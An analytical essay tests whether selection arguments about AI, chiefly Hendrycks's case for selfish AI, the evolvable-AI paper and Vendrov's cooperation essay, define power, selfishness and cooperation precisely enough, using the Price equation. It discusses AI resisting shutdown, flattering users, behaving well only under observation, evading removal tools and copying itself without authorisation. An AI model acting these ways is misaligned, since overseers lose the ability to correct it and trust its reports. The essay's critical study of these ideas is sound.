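# Are power-seeking, cooperation and agency defined well enough to say which of them selection favours in AI?

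## What a selection argument must establish

Some researchers expect selection to favour AI systems that seek power, and others expect it to favour systems that cooperate. A third group holds that "power", "cooperation" and "agency" are too vague to support either claim.

A selection argument starts from a process of copying, adoption or training in which some systems do better than others, and infers which traits later systems will have. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, quote two such arguments with opposite conclusions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that if people program general AI wrongly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2015 that a learned system that failed to do what people wanted would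 soon die out, and that systems slightly better at serving people would multiply. Both men appeal to evolution but have different selectors in mind, and neither quotation settles which selector AI systems will face.

A trait is a property that only some members of a population have, or that they have to differing degrees. The fitness of a system is the rate at which people or machines copy it or keep it for the next round. A trait is heritable if later versions of a system tend to keep it. A lineage is a system together with all its descendants. "Selection favours this trait" means that systems with the trait leave more copies than systems without it, whether or not anyone intends that result.

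### Four processes called selection

The closest parallel to biology would be a population of AI systems that copy themselves without human approval and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich call such systems "feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Computer viruses already copy themselves without approval, but most have no source of variation and so do not evolve.

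Human choice among systems works differently. Developers decide which models to release, and customers decide which to use. Boudry and Friederich point out that an ordinary market already has the ingredients of evolution: products vary, new products descend from older ones, and buyers' preferences determine which product lines continue. The outcome may be one that no buyer or seller wanted. Darwin allowed for this when he distinguished "methodical" breeding, in which the breeder has a result in mind, from "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to.

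Training is a third process. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers its behaviour depends on, to improve the model's score. This usually changes one model step by step, with no population in which some members outbreed the rest, even though people often say that training "selects" certain behaviour.

Finally, in deliberate design, someone foresees what a change will do and makes it for that reason. Aircraft improved partly through trial and error and partly because engineers understood aerodynamics. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to develop in the same mixed way, with large leaps and wholesale replacements as well as small modifications. The designers could also be AI systems, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models that case.

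A commercial model passes through several of these processes. Engineers design it, an algorithm trains it, managers choose it over other candidates, and customers decide whether to adopt it. The process is breeder selection when people set the criteria and control the copying, and ecosystem selection when the outcome arises from open competition. Markets lie somewhere between the two. The difference strongly affects which traits spread. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing, but they have also produced fighting dogs. An army that chose its AI systems for lethality would fully control their reproduction, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

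### Lewontin's conditions

The standard test for whether evolution by natural selection can occur at all comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, so that fitness is heritable.

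The conditions are deliberately general. They do not require genes, since inheritance can work through any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents, including culture. They do not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more nutrient broth than they can use, and natural selection still occurs if one divides faster than the other.

Later writers have corrected this wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height then stops affecting reproduction. Lewontin's own later versions make the same change. Godfrey-Smith also shows that counting offspring can mislead. If one type of cell splits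 in two every day and another every second day, each cell leaves exactly two offspring, yet the faster type takes over. Fitness therefore has to be a rate. Similarly, a developer that replaces its models every three months may outpace one that replaces them yearly, even if each model leaves a single successor line.

Lewontin's three conditions are so weak that meeting them establishes little. They hold for feral software, for a product line in a competitive market and for dogs in a kennel. Godfrey-Smith adds that they can hold when variation is directed towards a purpose, as in engineering, although selection may then explain less of the result. If AI development satisfies the conditions, some traits may spread through selection, but this doesn't establish which traits or how fast.

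### The Price equation

A formula that George Price derived around 1970 makes those further questions precise. Price was a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later took up evolutionary theory in London. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, his equation is:

W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

For a population of AI systems and a trait that each system either has or lacks, the symbols have these meanings:

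- zᵢ is the trait value of system number i: 1 if the system has the trait, 0 if it does not.
- wᵢ is the fitness of system i, here the number of copies it leaves.
- W is the average number of copies per system.
- ΔZ is the change in the average trait value from one round to the next. With values of 1 and 0, that average is simply the share of systems that have the trait.
- Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait value of system i's copies and the value of system i itself. It is zero when copying is faithful.
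- Cov is the covariance, the average of w times z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when systems with the trait tend to leave more copies.
- E is the average over all the systems in the first round.

The covariance term measures selection. The other term collects every change that happens between a parent and its copies, and biologists call it transmission.

Take ten systems, four with a trait and six without, and let every copy be faithful.

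| | Systems | Trait value | Copies each | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Without the trait | 6 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| All systems | 10 | 0.4 on average | 2.4 on average | 24 |

Only the four carriers contribute to the average of w times z, which is 4 × 3 ÷ 10, or 1.2. Subtracting 2.4 × 0.4, or 0.96, leaves a covariance of 0.24. The transmission term is zero, so the trait's share rises by 0.24 ÷ 2.4, or 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5. A direct count gives the same result, since 12 of the 24 copies have the trait.

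If 3 of the carriers' 12 copies lose the trait through copying errors, the transmission term is −0.3, which outweighs the 0.24. Carriers still leave more copies on average than other systems do, but the trait's share falls from 0.4 to 0.375. Showing that selection favours a trait therefore does not establish that the trait will become more common. The encyclopedia entry draws a matching distinction between a "focused" use of "natural selection", which covers only the first term, and a "capacious" use, which covers the whole cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance.

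In human culture, the gap between the two claims can be wide. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but still forgot details. Selection favoured simple songs in the first version, was absent in the second and favoured elaborate songs in the third. Songs became simpler along nearly identical curves in all three, so an observer who saw only the trend could not have told which version produced it.

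The same difficulty will arise with AI wherever designers help shape each new version. If successive models become more cautious, the cause may be selection, because customers preferred cautious models, or transmission, because engineers made each model more cautious than its predecessor. Training is harder to classify. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* treats natural selection and learning in one framework, which splits change in an average into change in how common each value is and change in the values themselves. But if the unit is a single model in training, the population has one member, so the covariance that measures selection is zero and the whole change falls into the transmission term. Calling training selection therefore requires naming another unit, such as the candidate parameter settings that the algorithm keeps or abandons.

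Every selection argument must specify its unit. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) lists four parts of a claim about selection: the unit (what leaves copies), the arena (the population of those units), the character (the trait) and the target (the measure of fitness). A trait can benefit one unit and harm another. Lewontin describes gene variants in mice that reach more than their fair share of the sperm, but kill or sterilise animals that inherit them from both parents, and can drive a small population to extinction. Similarly, a behaviour that wins a model more users might ruin the firm that sells it. A forecast about AI therefore depends on whether the unit is a parameter setting, a model, a product line or a firm.

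*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes the equation as a mathematical equivalence that re-expresses a change that has already happened, so any study of what happens next needs further assumptions. If the copies in the example keep copying at their parents' rates, the share rises again, from 0.5 to 0.6, but the equation cannot establish that they will. Some critics have compared the formula to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. On this view, the equation is valuable because it defines selection, and anything further has to come from evidence about actual systems.

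### When success is part of the definition

Suppose someone now defines the trait as "leaves more copies than average". In the example, the four systems that leave 3 copies have this trait, because 3 is more than 2.4, and the six that leave 2 copies lack it. The covariance is 0.24, as before, but now it could not have been zero or negative. In any population whose members differ in fitness, whether they are AI systems, mice or songs, those above the average leave more copies than the rest. Knowing this would not have let anyone predict, before the copying, which of the ten systems would spread or how they would behave.

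The positive covariance does not even guarantee that the trait becomes more common. If the lineages that leave 3 copies displace all the others, the average rises to 3 and no system exceeds it. The share of systems with the trait then drops to zero, although no surviving system has changed.

Evolutionary theory has faced a version of this problem since Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry recounts, critics objected that if the fittest are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the principle is a tautology. Most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. An organism can be likely to leave many offspring and by bad luck leave none, just as a fragile glass may never break. That disposition is hard to specify, because it depends on more than an organism's expected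 number of offspring. A type that leaves 2 offspring every year multiplies fourfold in two years, while a type that alternates between 1 and 3 has the same yearly average but multiplies only threefold. Nobody has found a complete list of the corrections that the expected number needs.

The dispositional answer is enough to justify using the word "fitness" in selection arguments about AI, because fitness is supposed to be about copying. It doesn't help with a trait whose definition includes success, because "systems disposed to leave more copies will probably leave more copies" is no more informative to a forecaster than the earlier version.

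Real definitions are seldom so plainly circular. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* chapter, for instance, defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. That definition already links selfishness to propagation, but an argument still needs evidence that the systems that spread do so at others' expense.

### Four tests

These results yield four tests for any claim that selection favours a trait in AI systems.

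1. Independence: an observer can tell whether a system has the trait without counting the system's copies.
2. Variation: the systems in the population differ in the trait.
3. Transmission: copies or successors tend to keep the trait.
4. Constancy: the word for the trait means the same in the premise as in the conclusion.

The independence requirement rules out the circular definition above. The variation requirement follows from the covariance term, which Gardner rewrites as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In the worked example, the variance is 0.24 and the slope is 1, because having the trait adds one copy. If all ten systems had the trait, the variance would be zero and selection among them could not change the trait's frequency, however useful it was. An argument that every advanced AI system will seek power therefore leaves no variation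 in power-seeking for selection to act on.

The transmission test requires that the carriers leaving many copies also pass on the trait. According to the encyclopedia's entry on natural selection, the philosopher Samir Okasha observed that a trait can fail to spread even when its carriers have more offspring than average and parents resemble their offspring. In the example above, suppose two of the four carriers leave 5 copies each, but all of those copies lose the trait, perhaps because customers retrain the models they like best. The other two carriers leave 1 copy each, and those copies keep it. Carriers still average 3 copies, and their copies are still more likely than others to have the trait, but its share falls from 4 in 10 to 2 in 24.

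Constancy, which requires each term to keep the same meaning throughout an argument, is the easiest test to fail without noticing. Suppose someone observes that customers prefer AI agents that can obtain the data and tools a task requires, calls this ability "power", and concludes that selection will produce agents that take power from people. Both claims may be true, but the first doesn't support the second, because "power" has changed meaning. The meaning of "selection" can shift in the same way. Boudry and Friederich argue that this happens in the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's case that natural selection will favour selfish AI. In their reading, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind, unguided selection. They think that whether breeding counts as natural selection is merely a question of wording, provided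 the answer stays the same throughout the argument.

A claim that passes all four tests can still be false. A selection argument about AI also needs evidence that the trait raises fitness in the environment that AI systems will actually meet, because a trait can be an advantage in one environment and not in another. Lewontin reviews an example from Sol Spiegelman's group, which experimented on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that slowed copying, a mutant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

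### A route that needs no evolution

Many predictions of power-seeking AI rest on instrumental convergence rather than selection. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his Self-Aware Systems website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if someone switches it off, so even this harmless-sounding goal gives it a reason to protect itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, stated the general thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents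 with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so. This reasoning is about what a goal-directed system would choose, and it could apply to a single system with no rivals, ancestors or copies, so variation and transmission are irrelevant to it. Independence and constancy still apply in adapted form, since "power" must not simply mean "whatever helps an agent reach its goals", and the power that is useful for most goals must be the same power that people fear losing.

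## The case that selection favours selfish and power-seeking AI

The best-known argument that evolution will make AI dangerous comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that if AI systems differ from one another, and companies and armies keep copying the ones that work best, the most influential systems will tend to be selfish even if nobody intends that. Unlike instrumental convergence, this argument does not depend on AI systems working out what would help them reach their goals. But Hendrycks uses "selfish" in several senses. In one sense, selection favours selfishness by definition, so the claim implies nothing about harm to people. In the other senses, the claim would be alarming if true, but his evidence from biology does not establish it.

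### Hendrycks's premises

The argument is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to decide what their systems are like. To show that selection can act on AI, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's three conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness.

Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because he expects there to be many of them rather than a single dominant one. Individuals, companies and armies will each adapt general-purpose models to their own needs, producing agents that differ in their goals, planning ability and understanding of the world. The agents will also differ in their side-constraints, which are the limits users place on how an agent pursues its task. For example, one company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a rival might only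 tell its agent not to get caught breaking it.

Retention requires only that each version resemble earlier ones. Developers often make a new model by modifying an old one, and agents may come to design or imitate other agents. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, whether people copy it, imitate it or adopt it. He expects more accurate, efficient and adaptable agents to propagate further, as some web browsers did. Google Chrome won users with features such as tabs, video and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer fell behind. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which shares Chrome's underlying technology.

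The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother can then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon become rarer. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can also produce altruism, but argues that its usual causes, such as reciprocity and kinship, would mostly lead AI systems to help one another rather than people.

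Hendrycks uses the field's history to argue that selection may come to dominate AI development. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Since the 2010s, the leading systems have instead learned from data, which makes them more capable but much harder to understand. Developers accepted this trade-off because they were competing on performance, and Hendrycks expects them to keep doing so. Selection could also act quickly, since millions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime.

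### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks describes selfishness as behaviour "which increases propagation, often at the expense of others", and adds that the word "does not refer to conscious selfish intent". An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish by this definition, whatever its aims.

The problem is the word "often". If selfishness doesn't require harm to others, any behaviour that helps a system spread is selfish. Hendrycks sometimes uses "selfish" this way, describing selfish organisms simply as those that tend to improve the chances of their own information spreading. Chrome's tabs would count as selfish, and so would honesty and obedience if customers preferred honest, obedient assistants. In this sense, the claim that selection favours selfishness fails the independence test, because it means only that selection favours whatever helps a system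 spread.

If selfishness requires harm to others, the claim that selection favours selfish AI could be false, so it is worth testing. AI systems can also spread by benefiting the people who copy them, so a forecaster would need evidence that harmful systems spread faster than harmless ones.

Suppose a market contains ten AI assistants. Five are honest, and each leaves 3 copies. The other five manipulate their users, and each leaves only 2, because some users notice and cancel. If every copy is faithful, 15 of the 25 copies are honest, so the honest share rises from 50% to 60%. The honest assistants are the selfish ones in the propagation sense, because honesty raises propagation in this market, but the manipulators are the selfish ones in the harm sense. Selection here therefore favours selfish assistants in the propagation sense but not in the harm sense.

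If users rarely noticed manipulation, the manipulative assistants might be copied more than the honest ones, and they would then be "selfish" in both senses. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on real markets working this way. Only evidence about how users, buyers and developers behave can show whether they do.

### How the meaning shifts during the argument

In his introduction, Hendrycks infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, which he explains as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This conclusion about motives doesn't follow from the definition, which concerns behaviour. The AI that puts someone out of work may be doing exactly what its owner asked, which would make it selfish by the definition even though it is cooperating fully with its owner.

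Hendrycks and his co-authors changed the meaning of "selfish" again in a follow-up, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which defines selfish traits as those "that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". This definition requires harm to people but no longer requires propagation, so a system could be selfish even if nobody ever copied it. One example is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AI systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

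| What makes a system "selfish" | Does selection favour it by definition? | Does it imply harm to people? |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves in ways that raise its own propagation | Yes | No |
| It raises its own propagation at others' expense | No, because systems that benefit others may spread faster | Only if the others are people |
| It has no motivation to cooperate with humans | No | Not by itself |
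| It expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense | No | Yes |

The victims in the premise also differ from those in the conclusion. A male lion that kills cubs harms the offspring of its rivals, so the nearest AI parallel is a system that sabotages competing systems. People are usually an AI product's customers and developers, who decide whether to copy it, rather than its rivals. Liver flukes are a closer parallel because they exploit other species, but ants do not decide which flukes reproduce. Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this difference, comparing AI development to the domestication of animals.

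Hendrycks also claims more broadly that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. Even if this is true, buyers choose between AI systems rather than between species, and they may choose the system that serves people better. People and AI systems compete directly for some jobs, and Hendrycks expects the speed and ability of AI systems to give them a growing advantage. But AI systems could win those jobs by being more competent, without being selfish.

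Hendrycks treats self-preservation and power-seeking as separate traits that could each raise a system's fitness. He writes that "by definition" an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate. This holds only if self-preservation means continuing to exist. If it means acting to prevent shutdown, an AI that never resists shutdown could still spread widely because people like using it.

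He describes more than one way power-seeking could spread. An agent with more influence and resources may be better at achieving its creator's goals, which encourages people to adopt it, and these customers get what they want. An agent might also coerce its users into keeping it, which takes away their freedom to choose. An argument that calls both kinds of agent "power-seeking" without distinguishing them fails the constancy test.

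The variation test is easier to meet, since different users will plausibly set different limits on their agents. Transmission is harder to establish, because successors can be broadly similar to their predecessors, which Hendrycks calls retention, without keeping the selfish behaviour. For example, a developer could retrain each new version against manipulation and keep almost everything else.

Hendrycks concludes that because three basic conditions guarantee evolution by natural selection, only the intensity of the evolutionary pressure remains in question. But its direction is also in question, because all three conditions hold in the imaginary market above, where the population becomes more honest.

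### Predicting particular behaviours

The argument is much stronger without the word "selfish". Hendrycks names several concrete behaviours and gives a reason each might spread. An observer could check whether an AI shows these behaviours before counting any copies of it.

One such behaviour is being hard to deactivate. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to turn off with one so entangled in daily operations that turning it off would be costly. Managers will probably keep the entangled one longer. An auditor could measure this trait in advance by estimating how much time and money replacing the AI would take. A successor that took over the same connections would inherit the trait.

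The browser example suggests that being hard to remove can delay a product's replacement without preventing it. As Hendrycks recounts, Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and made some websites depend on it, but people still abandoned it when it became slow and unreliable. Being hard to remove is also a much milder trait than resisting shutdown. An old payroll program can be very hard to replace without doing anything to stop its owners from replacing it.

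Hendrycks also predicts that agents with weaker side-constraints will outperform agents with stronger ones. His reasoning is that an agent that only has to avoid getting caught has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. If it chooses well, it should do at least as well at its task, and occasionally better. Testers could find out which constraints an agent follows by giving it opportunities to break the law.

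Doing better at a task raises an agent's fitness only if the people who copy it care mainly about results. If customers, insurers or regulators check which constraints an agent follows, one that is willing to break the law may lose business before it does so. Hendrycks imagines an agent that risks getting caught only if the expected fines are smaller than the profits. His prediction is therefore most plausible where detection is rare and fines are low, and researchers could test it by comparing industries that differ in those respects.

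Agents may also spread by appearing more useful than they are. People who train AI systems reward answers they believe are true, so they reward false answers when they are mistaken. This could produce systems that tell users what they want to hear. A tester could check for this trait by asking the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions and seeing whether the answer changes.

The argument that selection favours concealment is perhaps the most general, because any test that removes systems for misbehaving under observation will spare those that misbehave only when unobserved. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and allowed higher emissions on the road. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on human societies, which have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because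 aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment. The prediction holds for AI only if some systems can tell a test from ordinary use and testers do not improve their tests fast enough to catch them.

Hendrycks's most extreme prediction is about AI systems that can edit their own values. He argues that systems that valued their own propagation above everything else would outcompete the rest, until every successful system valued fitness most. Valuing propagation passes the independence test, because wanting to spread is different from spreading. But this mechanism only works if systems have considerable control over their own copying. As long as people decide what to copy, a system that wants to spread has to do work that people value, and it may have no advantage over a system that only wants to do the work well.

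None of these predictions depends on a general law that evolution produces selfishness. Each could be true while the others are false, so they do not automatically add up to a forecast that humans will lose control. For example, flattery might spread among consumer chatbots, and weak constraints among trading agents, without any one system having both traits. Forecasting that a single system will be deceptive, lawless and hard to stop requires evidence that these traits occur together, or that having one makes the others more useful.

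### Evolvable AI

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels start from a system's capacity to evolve, then ask which traits would result. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They warn in the title of a new "major transition" in evolution, a change in the organisation of life comparable to the origin of multicellular organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

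This definition avoids the circularity of Hendrycks's definition, because a system can be able to evolve without evolving in any particular direction. The direction depends on the kind of selection. The distinction between breeder and ecosystem selection comes from this paper.

Developers already practise breeder selection when they generate many versions of a prompt or a model, test them all and build on the best. The resulting systems should have the traits that people test for, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry still see dangers. Farmers have mostly bred animals and crops for traits that do not affect how easy they are to control. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which could close "the very gap that enables human control", according to a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

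*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge a system by its outward behaviour. This makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a failure happens once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

Selection may also change after a system's release. A firm might select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, attackers may favour offensive ability, and markets may reward a fast launch over a safe one. Each is a separate prediction about a named group of selectors, and researchers can check whether that group chooses as predicted.

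The paper's examples of ecosystem selection include Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. As Boudry recounts, digital evolution of this kind has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, deception and arms races. These results show that such behaviours can evolve in software, but they are weaker evidence about commercial AI, which people adopt for the work it does.

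The paper's clearest prediction about ecosystem selection is that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI will favour systems that can escape control, just as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 programs are copying themselves without permission, and 10 of them can evade a removal tool. If the tool deletes 99% of the others, about 10 ordinary programs survive alongside the 10 evaders, whose share rises from 1% to about half. The tool has removed about 98% of the programs, but it doesn't work on about half of those left.

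This prediction can pass all four tests. Researchers can try the tool on a program in isolation before they know how many copies it will leave. The programs differ in their ability to evade the tool, faithful copying preserves that ability, and "evasion" means the same thing throughout. But the prediction assumes that programs are already copying themselves outside human control. Müller and colleagues suggest that deception could help bring this about, because AI systems could use it to gain leverage over people and then use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour.

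### Whether the newer terms are tighter

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry improve on Hendrycks by defining their central term without reference to success or harm, and by predicting many behaviours that are specific enough to test. But they still use the word "selfish", in quotation marks, for traits that later stages of selection might bring back. The label again covers behaviours that benefit different parties. A system that holds users' attention earns money for the platform that chose it, while a program that evades deletion may benefit only its own lineage.

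The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" also combine two questions, namely who sets the criteria and who controls the copying. The answers can come apart.

| | People control copying | People do not control copying |
|---|---|---|
| People set the criteria | A firm tests its own models and builds on the best | Users freely download, modify and share a model |
| Criteria emerge from competition | Tierra, running in a sealed environment | Feral programs spread across the internet |

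Only the top-left case (breeder selection) and the bottom-right case (ecosystem selection) are clear. Müller and colleagues think that freely downloadable models are closer to an ecology than to animal husbandry, while Boudry sees the people who use these models as many independent breeders. Classification is difficult even for a single research system. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write modified versions of them and tests the results. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe such techniques as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. But this is still breeding if the criterion is who sets the goals, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

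The word "Darwinian" in the definition is also broader than it looks. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, evolvable AI could inherit "acquired" traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Such improvements count as transmission in the Price equation, so even very rapid change would not be evidence of which traits selection favours.

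The paper mainly recommends that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would keep systems in the table's left-hand column, but it would not determine what people select for. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to establish when a deployment has become evolvable enough to justify controls on its replication, inheritance or selection. The assessment would have to measure control over copying separately from control over the selection criteria, because people can lose one while keeping the other.

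## The case that selection favours cooperation, and what cooperation means

Evolution can also be read as evidence for the opposite forecast. In October 2022, Ivan Vendrov published *Cooperators are more powerful than agents*, a short essay he labelled "very speculative", on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He was answering the belief that systems that plan and seek power will outcompete everything else in the long run. A few months earlier, for example, *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) had offered a theory of agency meant to explain, among other things, why AI agents should be useful for many important tasks. Vendrov thought it at least as plausible that cooperation determines what survives.

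Vendrov accepts that agency and cooperation go well together, and expects future systems to have plenty of both. But he thinks power-seeking and cooperation are mutually exclusive. He infers that instrumental convergence may not lead to power-seeking if the world selects for cooperation more strongly than for agency. This inference depends on the exclusivity claim, because selection for cooperation gives no protection against power-seeking if one system can both cooperate and seek power.

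### Biomass as a measure of power

Vendrov's main evidence is biomass, the total mass of a species' living matter. He treats it as a measure of power because it shows how much matter organisms directly control, and because evolution has been optimising it for billions of years. Bacteria, plants and fungi make up more than 99% of it, and none of them is much of an agent. When he adjusts very roughly for size and speed, two groups stand out. Humans make up about half the biomass of all large animals. Eusocial insects, such as ants and termites, live in colonies with a division of labour. They make up 2% of insect species but most insect biomass. Ants cannot plan, and Vendrov thinks central planning was not essential to the success of human societies either. In both groups, more individuals can work together than in comparable species. Humans also cooperate across time, since each generation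 inherits language, mathematics and scientific method from earlier ones.

The insect comparison is more informative than the human one, because humans are unusually good at both planning and cooperating, so we can't tell which trait explains their success. Even if "most" insect biomass means only half, the average eusocial species has 49 times the biomass of the average other insect species, and this difference doesn't depend on planning by individual ants. But counting species instead of biomass gives a different result, since 98% of insect species are not eusocial. Living in large colonies may be very successful even though few lineages evolve it.

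Biomass is a poor measure of power, though. Livestock make up most of the non-human biomass of large animals. By this measure cattle are among the most powerful animals on Earth, yet farmers decide when they breed and when they die. Biomass better reflects how well a lineage has spread than how able it is to achieve a wide range of goals. A simple program installed on a billion phones would also have spread widely without being able to do much.

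The adjustment also affects the result. Vendrov sets aside plants, fungi and bacteria because they don't seem to control their matter as animals do. Plants and fungi move it very slowly, and bacteria are very small and simple. This may be reasonable, but control over matter is closer to agency than to cooperation. Without the adjustment, the leading organisms are mostly plants, which are not known for agency or cooperation.

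Vendrov's other evidence came from AI. In 2022 the most promising systems were language models, which learn from what people have written, while deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn rewards, seemed to have lost ground. He acknowledged that the trend might be temporary, and it did not last. Developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, so agency and learning from culture are no longer rival approaches in recent AI progress.

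Vendrov considers several explanations for why evolution produced so few planners. One is that agents are like bicycles, very efficient but impossible for evolution to build by small steps. Training also works by small steps, so it might not produce agents either, but human designers could. If this explanation is correct, the biological record offers little reassurance about AI. Another is that organisms usually gain more by spending energy on communication than on further thought. The explanation he finds most hopeful is that cooperation is instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with very different goals would all have reason to cooperate.

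### Positive-sum and zero-sum

The essay did not define cooperation. When a reader asked for a definition, Vendrov replied that he meant "entities that try to engage in positive-sum interactions with other entities", as opposed to power-seekers, which "try to win zero-sum conflicts". An interaction is positive-sum if the parties' gains exceed their losses, as in a trade that leaves both better off. It is zero-sum if one party can gain only what another loses.

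The reader had suggested that cooperation might be mere complicity. A hammer can be used for whatever its user wants, including attacking someone. Vendrov's definition excludes the hammer because a hammer doesn't try to do anything, but the word "try" is ambiguous. If trying requires having a goal in view, ants may not qualify as cooperators, though they are the best evidence that cooperation succeeds without planning. If trying means only behaving in ways that tend to produce joint gains, ants qualify, but so might a hammer in a carpenter's hands. The definition needs a further condition, perhaps that a cooperator behaves differently towards different partners. Vendrov accepted that complicity is not enough and added that selection favours cooperation only where entities can punish defectors, meaning those that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. That condition concerns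 the environment, so it doesn't help an observer decide whether a given system is a cooperator.

The distinction matters for AI because many products are more like tools than partners. An assistant that carried out every instruction would be pleasant to work with, but it would also help a user commit fraud. Customers who chose such assistants would be selecting for compliance, which benefits the user and may harm other people.

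Cooperation does not exclude power-seeking. In a simple case, three parties, A, B and C, each start with resources worth 4. A and B can trade with each other and leave C alone, or they can work together to seize C's resources.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interacts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A and B trade | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| A and B join forces against C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

In the bottom row, the interaction between A and B is positive-sum, since their joint resources rise from 8 to 12. Their conflict with C is zero-sum, because they gain the 4 that C loses. By Vendrov's definitions, joining the alliance is therefore both cooperation and power-seeking. If resources determine how many copies each party leaves, selection favours raiders, who end with 6 each, over traders, who end with 5. If C's defence made each attacker lose 2, raiding would leave A and B with only 4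 each, and selection would favour trade.

There are many such alliances in biology and history. The reader who brought up the hammer also observed that cooperating groups, from the cells of complex organisms to tribes, arose with boundaries around them while competing fiercely with outsiders. Another reader warned of mechanisms that cooperate with their own kind in order to defect against everyone else, such as an army against humanity, humanity against cows and chickens, or a superintelligence with many cooperating parts against people. This reader thought such groups might eventually lose to broader alliances but could do great damage first.

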